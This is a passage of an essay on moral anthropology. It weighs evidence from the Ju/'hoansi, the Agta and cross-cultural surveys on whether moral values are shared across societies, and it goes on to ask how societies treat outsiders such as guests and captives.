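The responses to complaints were less orderly than the four steps suggest. In 66 of the 171 cases the target heard the complaint and made no visible response, and Wiessner estimates that only about a third of those complaints changed anyone's behaviour. One respected cattle owner listened to a lot of criticism for acting like a big shot and failing to share meat. He then remarked that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it and gave the meat away. In 22 cases people took or considered corrective action,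 and in 12 the others told the accuser to stop. They thought some of these accusers were merely jealous of someone's possessions.

In 1974 two groups withdrew to their summer lands and made it known that visitors were not welcome. Those left behind repeatedly recited genealogies to show that they had at least as good a claim to the land. This is very like what Walker describes, since they were using a story about relationships to try to settle who owed access to whom. One group came back briefly and invited others to join it. The other stayed away until the dry season, and the tension lasted for years.

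Between the two periods, people came to complain less about neglect by their kin, once the government began to supply food rations and old-age pensions, and more about drunkenness, as alcohol became easier to get in town. This is some evidence that what people police changes with how they live. It is weaker evidence that their values changed, because someone with a pension has less reason to complain about a stingy nephew even if she thinks as badly of stinginess as ever. Wiessner also warns that she collected the notes for other purposes, without random sampling, and that one offence could lead to several conversations.

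A settlement between two people may not become a guide for others, either. Singh and Garfield (2022) studied formal penalties among the Mentawai of Indonesia and concluded that the penalties did more to restore cooperation between the two parties than to enforce norms. If that is common, many disputes end at the third step.

In *Embers of Society* (2014), Wiessner used her 1974 material to compare talk by day with talk around the fire at night. She included conversations among five or more adults that lasted at least 20 to 30 minutes (Peaceful Societies website). Of the 122 daytime conversations, 34% were criticism, complaint and conflict, 31% dealt with economic matters such as hunting plans, and only 6% were stories (Los Angeles Times, 2014). At night, 81% were stories, 7% were complaints and 4% dealt with economic matters (South China Morning Post).

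The Ju/'hoansi did most of their blaming by day and most of their storytelling after dark, but the subjects overlapped. People who had spent the afternoon discussing a couple's marital trouble might tell stories that night about marriages long ago. According to Peaceful Societies, the tellers didn't moralise or single out heroes. It is reasonable to assume that listeners drew lessons anyway, but the comparison measured only what people talked about, not how the talk affected them.

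### Storytellers and sharing in Agta camps

In *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017) tried to measure how storytelling affects behaviour. They worked with the Agta, who live largely by fishing, hunting and gathering in the northern Philippines. Three elders told them four stories. In one, the male sun fights the female moon over which of them will light the sky. The moon proves just as strong, and they agree to take a shift each. The researchers also sorted 89 stories from seven foraging societies by subject and classed about 70% as concerning social behaviour.

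They then asked 297 Agta in 18 camps to name the best storytellers in their camp, with no limit on the number of names. Separately, 290 people played a game for rice. Each player looked at photographs of up to ten camp-mates and received one token for each of them. Each token was worth 125 grams of rice, roughly a meal, and the player decided in private whether to keep it or give it to a particular camp-mate. On average, players kept 62.6% of their tokens.

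Camps with more nominations for storytelling shared more rice. The average person was nominated by between 3% and 21% of the camp, depending on the camp, and each additional percentage point was associated with about 2.2 percentage points more rice given away. The size of this association is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 3.8 points. The analysis controlled for camp size and how closely people were related.

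Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are largely correlational and that cooperative camps might simply tell more stories. The method could also have contributed to the link. People could name as many storytellers as they liked, so a camp where everyone thinks well of everyone else would produce more nominations as well as more gifts of rice. The share of people who declined to name a storyteller ranged from zero in some camps to 62.5% in one. Smith and colleagues take this variation to reflect real differences in skill, but it could equally reflect differences in goodwill.

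They also argue that if storytelling were only a by-product of cooperation, people should choose their companions for other qualities, such as skill at finding food. But after allowing for kinship and other reputations, skilled storytellers had about twice other people's odds of being chosen to live with, while a reputation for fishing raised the odds by about half. Skilled storytellers also had about 0.5 more living children on average. These results suggest that the Agta value good storytellers, perhaps because they spread cooperative norms or because they are good company. An experiment that varied which stories people heard before they played the game would separate these explanations better.

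### Does the process make values or only spread them?

If hearing a story about the sun and the moon made people in the Agta experiment share more rice, that would show that stories can spread a value. To support constructivism, the experiment would also have to show that the value consists in the practice of telling stories, blaming and agreeing.

A jury goes through much the same steps as the hill villagers. Its members hear rival descriptions of what a man did, argue, and settle on one, and their verdict guides how others treat him afterwards. The verdict, together with the legal system behind it, makes him a convicted thief, but it does not determine whether he took the money, and a jury can convict an innocent man. Constructivists have to show that wrongness is more like the conviction, which the jury's decision creates, than like the theft, which the jury can be mistaken about.

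For some duties that seems right. A Ju/'hoan family's rights over a stretch of summer land seem to rest only on descent, use and the recognition of others, and the duty to let certain relatives in depends on the same things. The case is less clear when a group takes up the complaint of a disabled woman whose kin have neglected her. Local practice plainly determines which relatives should bring her food, but a realist can accept this and still hold that somebody ought to feed her whatever the practice is. *Morality in Culture* (2025) defends a general view of this kind, in which moral absolutes are abstract and each tradition gives them a specific local form. Wiessner's figures are consistent with that view.

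The constructivist also has to say which settlements create duties. As Heintz points out, people may follow a norm without holding the value behind it, and "there is no need for values if there are enough whips". Former Soviet intellectuals said after 1989 that they had gone along with the regime without approving of its abuses. If every stable settlement creates duties, then so does one that fear keeps in place. If only freely reached settlements count, the constructivist has to explain where that requirement comes from.

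Tom Tomlinson, a bioethicist, makes a similar objection to narrative ethics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that fitting someone's life story isn't enough to justify a choice, because we need ideals from outside the story to say which stories are worth living out. A swindler's life, for example, can be coherent. Walker's defenders could reply that these ideals come from other stories and practices, so people can test one part of their morality against another. The Ju/'hoansi seem to do this when they tell an accuser that she is only jealous and that her criticism is unfair. They treat her as mistaken, and a constructivist can say that she misapplied a standard the group shares.

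It is harder to say what mistake the old man in the hills has made if he still insists, after the family's version has won, that they owed the traveller a bed. For the constructivist, he was right before the road came and is wrong now, so his belief became false at some point in the argument, even though he had learned nothing new and overlooked nothing. That point can't be when everybody else agreed, because groups seldom agree completely. Wiessner recorded 128 cases of a group criticising someone together, and everyone present took part in only 43 of them.

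## Are any moral values found in every society?

A Ju/'hoan hunter who keeps too much meat for himself gets a reputation for stinginess, as he probably would in Oslo or Osaka. Widely shared values like this one cast doubt on the first step of the argument for cultural constructivism, that moral values vary from one society to another. They do vary to some extent, but if every society has the same basic values and the differences are only in detail, descriptive relativism is false.

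For a long time, people argued about this question mainly by citing examples. John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every moral principle had been condemned by at least one whole society. Sixty years later, David Hume thought that all nations and ages had esteemed justice, courage, friendship and fidelity. Prinz sided with Locke in 2007, concluding that nobody had yet identified a substantive moral rule that all societies share. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tried to settle the question by counting.

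### Seven problems of cooperation

According to their theory, morality-as-cooperation, morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation in human life. Natural selection produced some solutions, and people invented others. They take their idea of cooperation from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player can win only if the other loses. In a non-zero-sum game, both players can gain, or at least avoid a loss, by acting together. Because there are several kinds of non-zero-sum game, Curry and colleagues expect several kinds of moral value, and they identify seven.

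Helping relatives is one of the moral values found in every society. A gene that makes an animal help its kin can spread because the kin may carry copies of it. The biologist William Hamilton showed that the gene spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, *b* is the number the relative gains and *r* is how closely they are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the gene spreads if the sibling gains more than twice as many offspring as the helper loses.

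Loyalty and reciprocity help people work together. Hunters who want to drive game have to turn up at the same place on the same day, and shared customs and loyalties make that easier. A farmer who helps with a neighbour's harvest may get nothing back, and a rule of helping only those who return favours reduces that risk. The other four values help people settle conflicts without a damaging fight. When two men want the same carcass, one can show that he is strong and brave, and the other can defer to him. They can also divide it, and if they are equally powerful, models of bargaining predict equal shares. Another option is to leave it with whoever had it first.

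This notion of cooperation is very broad. Under it, a man who backs down from a bully is cooperating, because a fight would have left both of them worse off.

Curry and colleagues predict that people will think all seven kinds of behaviour morally good wherever these problems arise. But they add that people may condemn a cooperative act that gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other to rob a bank.

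### The survey of 60 societies

To test the prediction, Curry and colleagues used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies in which anthropologists have indexed each paragraph by subject. The archive includes a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions, chosen partly to limit the number that had borrowed customs from one another. For each society the archive has at least 1,200 pages, and at least one trained ethnographer lived there for more than a year and knew the language. Curry and colleagues took all the paragraphs indexed under ethics or norms and found more by searching for keywords. This gave them 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, the oldest published in 1704.

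Curry and Mullins each read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then went through the 1,426 paragraphs they had judged relevant. Agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.58 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce). It was worst for fairness, at 0.14, because the third coder had counted ordinary sharing, while Curry and Mullins meant only cases where people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute. The three then discussed their differences until they agreed. The final set had 962 judgements from 761 paragraphs, and all but one presented the behaviour as good.

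| Value | Behaviour | Paragraphs calling it good | Paragraphs calling it bad | Societies where coders found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property | Respecting others' possessions | 218 | 1 | 54 (90%) |
| Family | Helping kin | 214 | 0 | 47 (78%) |
| Group loyalty | Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 (73%) |
| Reciprocity | Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 0 | 43 (72%) |
| Respect | Deferring to superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 (58%) |
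| Bravery | Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 (53%) |
| Fairness | Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 (15%) |

The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. According to one ethnographer, they admired a man who stole openly, because it showed that he was not afraid of his victims. Seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk approved of respecting property. Curry and colleagues conclude that in this case one cooperative value, the display of dominance, outweighed another, respect for property.

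None of the seven values was found in all 60 societies. The study found an average of 4.4 per society, and only one each for the Somali and the Khasi. Curry and colleagues think this mostly reflects gaps in the archive, and societies with more paragraphs in the archive did tend to have more of the values (a correlation of 0.43). That seems right, since an ethnographer studying Somali camels may never have written down what Somalis think of cowardice. But with such gaps, the study is better evidence that no society rejects these values than that every society has them.

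Even the weaker claim is better supported for some values than for others. If 54 randomly chosen societies all approve of respecting property, one can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of all societies don't approve of it. For fairness, where the evidence comes from nine societies, that limit rises to about 28%.

### What the coding left out

The near-perfect score is also less surprising given that Curry and colleagues told coders to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Few ethnographers would use the word "loyalty" for something that the people they described despised, and "theft" already suggests that the taking was wrong. Some of the approval may therefore come from the ethnographer's choice of English words rather than from the people described. In the study's favour, the coders also looked for disapproval, and they disagreed only about whether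 a paragraph counted, never about whether it was positive or negative. In response to a reviewer, Curry and colleagues added that they had seen no explicit indifference to any of the seven behaviours, although they had not formally coded for it.

The coders recorded only whether a value was present, so they could not measure how strongly people held it or which value took priority when two conflicted. Besides the passage about the Chuuk, they noticed 18 in which values conflicted, half of them involving conflicts between family and group. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies usually put family first and others the group, and that some peoples felt an overwhelming duty to take revenge while others put the peace of the group first.

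The coding also did not show whom the values cover. The instructions for property include not stealing "from your group at least", so a people who robbed all their neighbours could still count as respecting property. Helping the group includes siding with it in a dispute, favouring its members and going to war for it. If every society holds this value, then every society thinks it good to favour insiders, which is hardly a moral code that a group's members and outsiders could share. The researchers' list also leaves out the hill people's duty to shelter strangers. They mention hospitality among the things that their theory may or may not turn out to explain.

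*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* provides further evidence that scope matters. It reports that people tended to condemn a wrong less severely when it happened far away or long ago, or when local authorities approved of it.

### Is all morality about cooperation?

The journal published the study with comments from other scholars and a reply. Most of the criticism concerned the theory, not the count. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere care how others treat the dead, and that no society is indifferent to sexual behaviour such as infidelity and bestiality. He argued that outrage at a man caught having sex with a pig has little to do with whether the man is a good cooperator. Bloom also thought that a rule against punching someone in the face might be closer to the core of morality than rules against cowardice or disrespect for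 property.

Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also psychologists, gave examples of moral rules that seem to make everyone worse off. They say the ban on killing cows in India has led to overgrazing and hunger. Many people oppose the sale of kidneys because they think the body is sacred, although a sale could benefit both parties. The philosopher David Wong said that morality also gives people ideals of a worthwhile life. Confucians, for example, admire a ritual partly for how gracefully someone performs it.

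Curry and colleagues replied that many of these rules may be cooperative. A corpse can spread disease, and infidelity breaks an exchange between partners. Hindus may protect the cow because they regard her as a mother, which would make the rule a family value. Curry and colleagues also said that hitting people isn't always wrong, since people approve of it in self-defence or as punishment, and that cooperation explains the difference. In response to Wong's ideals, they said that a fulfilling life includes many goods, such as beauty and freedom, but only the cooperative ones are moral.

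Some of these suggestions are plausible. But the reply handles apparent exceptions either by finding a cooperative purpose for them or by declaring that they are not moral, and almost any exception can be handled in one of these ways, as the suggestion about cows shows. Bloom had asked what would falsify the theory, and whether utilitarians who deny special duties to kin, or anarchists who reject deference, would count against it. Curry and colleagues answered that such people are outliers and that they had looked in their survey for whole societies like that. This is a good defence of the claim that no society condemns the seven behaviours. It doesn't support the much larger claim that morality consists of cooperation, but that claim isn't needed to answer whether there are shared values.

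Smith and Kurzban described an experiment in which the first player did three times as much work as the second, and the two then divided their earnings. The first player tended to think it fairer to divide them in proportion to work, and the second thought it fairer to divide them equally. Curry and colleagues accepted that people prefer the rules that suit them. So two people, or two societies, may both value fairness and still disagree about most of what it requires.

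Smith and Kurzban, who criticised a proposed universal, also generalised too quickly when they said that people think it impermissible to kill one person to save five, as in the trolley problem. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that horticulturalists in Nicaragua were very willing to accept killing one to save five.

### Counting words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the survey to the rest of the archive. They compiled lists of words associated with each value, such as "clan" for family and "split the difference" for fairness, along with lists for the corresponding vices. A program then calculated what percentage of the words in each paragraph came from each list. It analysed 9,653 paragraphs on ethics from 256 societies, including the original 60. Alfano and colleagues conclude that most of the seven values are present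 in most societies, with only small differences between regions or between farmers, herders and foragers.

The method is much cruder than human reading. On paragraphs that people had already coded, the program was right about 80% of the time, but most paragraphs do not mention any given value, so a program could do even better by marking every value absent. It flagged 579 paragraphs for family values, but human coders had found them in only 110 of those. It found fairness in 58% of the original societies, while human coders had found it in 15%. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge the overestimate, but argue that the error is probably about the same for the new societies, because paragraphs from both groups had similar scores, and that the real frequencies are therefore probably similar too. But the program found every value in a smaller share of the 196 new societies than of the original 60.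 It found reciprocity, for example, in 69% of the new societies and 88% of the original ones. This is some reason to doubt that the two groups are alike, although thinner records for the new societies could also explain the difference.

The program also can't distinguish praise from blame, so "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. The larger study therefore shows that ethnographers mention these subjects when writing about ethics in many more societies, but the evidence that people approve of the behavior still comes from the earlier coding.

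The most useful part may be the passages that Alfano and colleagues picked out and read themselves. They found several peoples who admired theft. A Bedouin could be proud of stealing an enemy's cattle. On Wogeo, an island off New Guinea, relatives treated it as a good joke when young men took vegetables from another village's gardens. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as conflicts between bravery and respect for property. That may be partly right, but the victims in both cases were outsiders, and it is just as natural to think that the rule against theft did not fully protect them. That explanation doesn't fit the Pashtun, who encouraged children to steal from one another as well as from other houses.

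In another passage, an ethnographer wrote that the !Kung, who include the Ju/'hoansi, attach no value to fighting, have no ideal of brave, aggressive manhood, and take great healers as their heroes. It is hard to see which other value competes with bravery here. Perhaps the !Kung admire other forms of courage, such as facing a lion, but then the universal value is broader than bravery in battle.

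Ethnographers sometimes disagree about the same people. One wrote that the Navajo insist on repaying every debt. Another reported that they regard help as free, and recalled a Navajo man who thanked him by saying, "you can do it again some day".

### What people list when asked

Both surveys looked for values specified in advance by the theory. In *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior*, Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues instead asked more than 600 people at eight sites to list up to five behaviours that make someone a good person and up to five that make someone a bad one. The sites included camps of Hadza foragers in Tanzania, villages in Fiji and Vanuatu, and a city in Siberia.

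Answers scored higher the earlier a person gave them. If a person listed *n* items, the item in position *k* scored (*n* + 1 − *k*)/*n*, so the first of five answers scored 1 and the last scored 0.2. An item's salience is its average score across everyone, counting zero for people who did not mention it. Apart from vague answers such as "has a good heart", the most salient marks of a good person were generosity (0.18), helpfulness (0.17) and honesty (0.14). The most salient marks of a bad person were theft (0.26), dishonesty (0.16) and violence (0.15).

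These are recognisable values, and they mostly concern how people treat one another. They only partly match the seven. Purzycki and colleagues could fit theft, generosity and helpfulness into the scheme, but found no obvious place for honesty, kindness, violence or the abuse of drink and drugs. Bravery is not among the most salient answers.

The sites also differed in what people thought of first:

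| Site | Most salient mark of a good person | Most salient mark of a bad person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Loving | Murder |
| Inland Tanna, Vanuatu | Hospitable | Theft |
| Coastal Tanna, Vanuatu | Generous | Theft |
| Yasawa, Fiji | Goes to church | Theft |
| Lovu, Fiji | Honest | Theft |
| Mauritius | Speaks well | Violence |
| Marajó, Brazil | Helpful | Ignorance or arrogance |
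| Kyzyl, Siberia | Honest | Dishonesty |

(For the Hadza and for Kyzyl, the table leaves out vague answers about being good, which came first.)

Lists like these show what comes to mind, not everything people believe. Only 178 of 643 people mentioned generosity, but the rest presumably did not approve of stinginess, and a Fijian who lists church attendance first may care just as much about honesty. So Purzycki and colleagues don't think their findings refute the theory. The findings are better evidence about people's priorities, though five answers is a tight limit even for that. Some of the agreement may also be recent. People at six of the eight sites follow Christianity, Hinduism or Buddhism, so missionaries, migrants and scriptures could have spread some of the shared values. For example, "speaks well" ranked high in both Mauritius and Lovu, where the participants were descended from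 Indian migrants.

### Accidents and blame

Societies that agree on a rule may still disagree about who has broken it. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told 322 people in ten societies short stories about a man who hit someone, stole a bag, poisoned a well or ate a forbidden food. Eight were small-scale societies, and the other two were Los Angeles and a village in Eastern Europe. In some versions the man acted on purpose, and in others he did it by accident, such as by mistaking the bag for his own. Other versions did not mention his intention but gave him a motive or a reason to avoid the act. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether he should be punished and what it would do to his reputation.

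Overall, intention or motive multiplied by about five the odds that people would judge an act one point more harshly on a five-point scale. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and the European village. Barrett and colleagues found no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or the people of Yasawa in Fiji. The effect also varied by act, with intention multiplying the odds by about 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo.

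With only about 32 participants per society, the study could have missed a real effect of intentions in two of them. Barrett himself and the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe later argued against concluding that some peoples care about intentions and others only about results. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021), they point out that every society in the study excused some acts because of the man's reasons, such as hitting someone in self-defence or to reach water for putting out a fire. They also cite fieldwork in Madagascar, where people believe that incest brings failed crops and dead children whether or not the couple knew they were related. Yet when someone breaks a neighbour's bucket by accident, the same people consider an apology and a replacement enough, while breaking it on purpose leads to a village assembly and extra damages.

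On this evidence, people everywhere sometimes take intentions into account, but societies differ over when and how much. People in Los Angeles would have a good deal of sympathy for a man who poisoned a well because he wrongly believed the powder was harmless, but people in some of the other societies judged him almost as harshly as a deliberate poisoner.

### Is morality a category that everyone has?

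*How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, an online critique of the ten-society study, objects that the study uses the word "moral" more than a hundred times without asking whether any notion of the moral applies across cultures. It also objects that the study assumes food taboos are a moral matter.

The philosopher Edouard Machery has developed a more general version of this worry. He accepts that all societies have norms, or rules about what people should and should not do. But he argues that the distinction between moral norms and others, such as rules of etiquette or religion, is a historical invention that only some societies have made. If he is right, asking whether all societies share the same moral values may be like asking whether they all have the same constitutional law, when some societies don't class any of their rules as constitutional.

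Purzycki and colleagues note that many peoples have no word for "moral". Researchers who wanted to ask the Tsimane' of Bolivia about the morally correct choice in a game had to use a word that means something like "appropriate". The lack of a word is some evidence that a people does not distinguish moral norms from other norms, but it is not conclusive, since people can make distinctions they have no name for.

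Better evidence would come from how people treat different rules. The psychologist Elliot Turiel held that people everywhere distinguish moral rules, which protect people's rights and welfare, from conventions, such as what to wear to a funeral. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) reviews studies that compared Americans with people in India and Brazil. The Indian and Brazilian participants treated as moral some matters, including matters of purity, that Americans regarded as convention or personal choice. Bentahila and colleagues conclude that Turiel's distinction does not apply to them. But the participants may make the same distinction and classify some matters differently, so Machery's argument needs more evidence than this.

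Supporters of morality-as-cooperation instead define morality by what it does, so a people can have a morality without having the concept, much as they can have a grammar without having heard of grammar. Alfano and colleagues compare morality to eating utensils, which take many forms but do the same job. This definition meets Machery's objection, but it limits what supporters can claim from the survey. The coders had accepted "good", "right", "virtue" and "duty" all as signs of moral approval, so the survey can't be used to answer Bloom's question of why people think of cooperation as a duty, when they might simply like it as they like ice cream. The survey found widespread approval of cooperation, some of it plainly in the form of duties, but it did not find a special moral kind of approval that is the same everywhere.

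Machery's argument helps constructivists less than it may appear to. People could have invented the category of morality without inventing the wrongness of cruelty, just as physicists can shape the theory of quarks without making quarks. The argument is also a problem for descriptive relativists, since a society without moral values in the narrow sense can't have moral values that differ from those of other societies.

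### Shared themes

For most purposes it is enough to ask whether societies approve of the same things, whatever they call the approval. The evidence suggests that they do, if those things are described in general terms. Nearly everywhere, people seem to think it good, other things being equal, to help relatives, return favours and leave other people's belongings alone. Locke was wrong if he meant that whole societies reject each of these.

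Moral values often conflict, even when people share them. Wong recalls that Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi taught that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. Both valued family, and presumably neither approved of stealing sheep. In Montenegro, according to an ethnographer whom Alfano and colleagues quote, people outside a feud badly wanted it to end, yet deeply respected a clan that kept trying to even the score. Disagreements about priority can therefore occur within one tradition, and even within one person, as well as between societies. Wong doubts that every serious conflict between values has a single correct answer.

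The first step of the constructivist's argument holds if it means that societies differ in how they rank their values, whom they apply them to and when they excuse a breach, but not if it means that societies have nothing important in common. Curry and colleagues' view is also close to the second step, that the variation follows ways of life. They predict that societies will give most weight to the kinds of cooperation they most depend on, though neither survey tested this. If they are right, people who trade with strangers, for instance, should care more about fair dealing than people who deal mainly with kin and chiefs.

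The hill people and the coast people could hold all seven values and still disagree about how to treat the traveller at the door. She is not a relative or a member of the group, and nobody there owes her a favour.

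## What does fieldwork show about the treatment of outsiders?

In *Folkways*, Sumner argued that early humans typically lived in small groups scattered over a territory. Each was a "we-group" to its own members, and everyone else belonged to an "others-group". Members lived together in peace and order, but their relation to outsiders was one of war and plunder, except where they had made agreements. In such a society, Sumner wrote, virtue "consists in killing, plundering, and enslaving outsiders".

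The French anthropologist Lévi-Strauss (1952) wrote in *Race et Histoire*, a pamphlet for a Unesco series against racism, that for tens of thousands of years large parts of the human species had no notion of a humanity that included everyone. For them, he argued, humanity stopped at the border of the tribe, the language group or even the village. His evidence was mostly the names peoples gave themselves and others. Many called themselves by a name meaning "the people" or "the good ones", and called their neighbours things like "ground monkeys" or "louse eggs".

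If this is right, the values that nearly every society holds are much less impressive than they look, because each society applies them only to its own members. But names are poor evidence of how people behave. Sumner reports that Greenlanders thought Europeans had come to learn good manners from them, and that their highest praise for a European was that he was, or soon would be, as good as a Greenlander. This is conceited, but it would be an odd thing to think about a creature outside morality. Lévi-Strauss tells a story about the Greater Antilles soon after Columbus, in which each side was unsure what the other was. While the Spaniards sent commissions to find out whether the islanders had souls, the islanders held white prisoners under water and watched to see whether the corpses would rot.

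The claim that outsiders count for nothing is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that people put their own group first. Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, starts from the philosopher Henri Bergson, who described a "closed society" whose members care nothing for the rest of humanity and are always ready for battle. Alexander points out that a group can put its own members first and still give outsiders some weight. For example, an ardent Manchester United supporter will help a Liverpool fan who has collapsed in the street. There is plenty of evidence for the weaker claim, which describes parochialism.

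Sumner himself mentioned exceptions. He wrote that, besides wives from other groups, the foreigners living in a we-group might be adopted persons, guest friends and slaves. He treated these as details, but adoption and guest-friendship are common, and both give an outsider claims on the group.

### Do loyalty and hostility go together?

Sumner thought that loyalty inside a group and hatred of outsiders grow together, because the danger of war forces people to keep the peace at home. If he was right, the groups that think best of themselves should keep the greatest distance from others.

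Marilynn Brewer and Donald Campbell tested this by surveying thirty ethnic groups in East Africa, and published the results in 1976. Brewer (1999) reports in *The Psychology of Prejudice* that members of almost all the groups rated their own group above every other on qualities such as honesty, friendliness and trustworthiness. The survey also measured social distance, or how close a relationship people would accept with members of another group. Across the thirty groups, the correlation between self-regard and social distance was about zero, so groups with higher self-regard did not tend to keep more distance from outsiders. One informant explained, "we have our ways and they have their ways."

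With only thirty groups, a real correlation of up to about 0.35 in either direction could easily have produced the same result. Nearly every group also thought well of itself, so there may have been little variation in self-regard to compare. The survey is still hard to reconcile with Sumner's view that the same situation produces both pride and hatred.

Brewer explains the result by the risks of cooperation. Someone who shares food or information with everybody will sometimes get nothing back. A clear group boundary limits this risk because members can trust one another, even those they have never met, without trusting everyone. Such a group has to exclude some people, but it doesn't have to be hostile to them. Hostility is more likely to come from a perceived threat. In a study of Black South Africans, those who identified more strongly with their own group had worse attitudes towards Afrikaners,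 but not towards English-speaking whites.

People also distinguish between kinds of outsider. LeVine and Campbell (1970), in *Ethnocentrism and Intergroup Relations*, reanalysed a 1961 survey in which people from twelve areas of Kenya said which other groups were the most and least friendly, which they would most and least like to live among, and which would cause the most and least trouble after independence. For each group, LeVine and Campbell subtracted the percentage of unfavourable answers from the percentage of favourable ones. The average was +23 for groups with a similar language and culture, −1 for groups of intermediate similarity and −10 for dissimilar groups. Distance had no clear effect on these attitudes once similarity was taken into account, although Sumner had thought that war was fiercest between close neighbours.

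Politics also affected how groups saw each other. The Kikuyu and the Luo were culturally dissimilar, but their leaders were allies in the party that was about to win power, and the two groups thought relatively well of each other. However, the survey is weak evidence of what most Kenyans thought, because it covered a hundred people in each area, 93% of them men and most of them from towns, in a country where most people farmed.

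Cashdan (2001), in *Ethnocentrism and Xenophobia*, ran a much broader test using a standard sample of 186 societies, chosen to be as independent of one another as possible in geography and language. Two researchers, Ross and Lang, had separately read the ethnographies for parts of this sample and rated how loyal people were to their ethnic group or wider society and how hostile they felt towards others. Cashdan compared these ratings with each other and with ratings of war and famine.

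| What Cashdan compared | Correlation | Number of societies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty and hostility (Ross's ratings) | −0.01 | 69 |
| Loyalty and hostility (Lang's ratings) | −0.06 | 64 |
| Loyalty and war with other societies | 0.44 | 59 |
| Loyalty and threat of famine | 0.39 | 44 |
| Hostility and war with other societies | 0.72 | 68 |
| Hostility and war within the society | 0.47 | 69 |

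(The last four rows use Ross's ratings of loyalty and hostility. Other researchers' ratings mostly gave weaker correlations.)

War and loyalty tend to go together, as Sumner said. But the last row suggests he was wrong to expect peace at home to accompany war abroad, because people were more hostile to outsiders where communities of the same society also fought each other. Hostility to outsiders seems to reflect how violent a place is in general.

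Famine was associated with loyalty to one's own group but not with hostility to outsiders. In Cashdan's example from Kenya, a cattle plague made groups more hostile to one another, but when the grain harvest failed, groups made formal peace and traded more. Those with the least food sent women and children to live with more fortunate groups in exchange for grain. These exchanges were peaceful, but the girls whose families sent them away may not have considered them kind.

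Ross's and Lang's scores correlated at only 0.37 for hostility and 0.54 for loyalty. With ratings this unreliable, even a perfect relationship between loyalty and hostility would show up as a correlation of about 0.45, so Cashdan could have missed a moderate one. But she had enough data to make it very unlikely that the two always go together.

This refutes Sumner's theory more than his claim about morality, because a people could wish its neighbours well and still think it owed them nothing. Attitude ratings can't settle what people think they owe outsiders, but customs for dealing with outsiders can help.

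### Guests

The invented hill people have many real counterparts. The British anthropologist Julian Pitt-Rivers compared their customs in *The law of hospitality* (2012), a reprint of a much older essay. It opens with the puzzle of why Odysseus, at the end of the *Odyssey*, slaughters the suitors who have settled in his house, when they have done little worse than behave badly. Pitt-Rivers argues that hospitality imposes duties on both sides. A host must protect and look after his guests, and guests must not insult the host or take over his role. The suitors broke the rules that protected them by helping themselves to Odysseus's food and courting his wife.

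Pitt-Rivers thought that the rules of hospitality deal with a real danger. A stranger has no local kin or reputation, so nobody knows what to expect of him. Some peoples test him first. Boas had described how Inuit communities in the Canadian Arctic welcomed an unknown visitor with a feast, at which he and a local man took turns hitting each other until one gave in. The fight gave the stranger a standing that people could recognise, and hospitality does the same more gently by making him a guest.

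The Latin words *hostis*, an enemy, and *hospes*, a host, are closely related. In *The return to hospitality*, Candea and da Col (2012) recall that the sociologist Marcel Mauss contrasted the two, and they stress that hospitality mixes generosity with subtle contests for power.

Andrew Shryock's hosts among the Balga Bedouin of Jordan took great pride in their generosity, which they said they had inherited from their fathers and grandfathers. They also said that a guest is the prisoner of his host. He sits where the host puts him, eats what the host serves and can't easily leave before the host is ready. But the host has to fear the guest too, because a dissatisfied guest may turn into a poet and ruin the family's name. By Bedouin custom, a guest could expect food and protection for about three days, even from people who might have robbed him had they met him in the desert.

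Hospitality to strangers is strong evidence against the idea that outsiders are owed nothing. The guest has a claim on the household because he is a stranger, and the household has to meet it whether or not it likes him. But the claim begins only when he reaches the door, runs out after a few days and never makes him a member of the group. Jordan's government has called Iraqi refugees "guests", which implies a welcome but not a right to stay.

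It is also unclear how far families shelter guests for the guests' own sake. A family can act out of concern for the stranger, fear of what the neighbours will think, or both. But its reputation would suffer only if the neighbours believed that strangers ought to be sheltered, so even the fear of disgrace presupposes the duty.

### Captives

The Iroquois, a league of five nations in what is now New York State, sometimes adopted captured enemies as relatives. The historian Daniel Richter described the practice in *War and Culture* (1983). When someone died, somebody else had to take over the dead person's name and duties. The women of the grieving household could call for a raid to bring back captives. The warriors gave each captive to a bereaved family, which decided whether to adopt the captive or have the captive killed. Families adopted most of the women and children, but were more likely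 to choose death for grown men, often by prolonged torture in front of the whole village.

An adopted captive took a dead person's name and place in the family, and the obligations that came with them. After epidemics and war killed much of the population in the seventeenth century, Jesuit missionaries estimated that adopted captives made up two-thirds of some villages.

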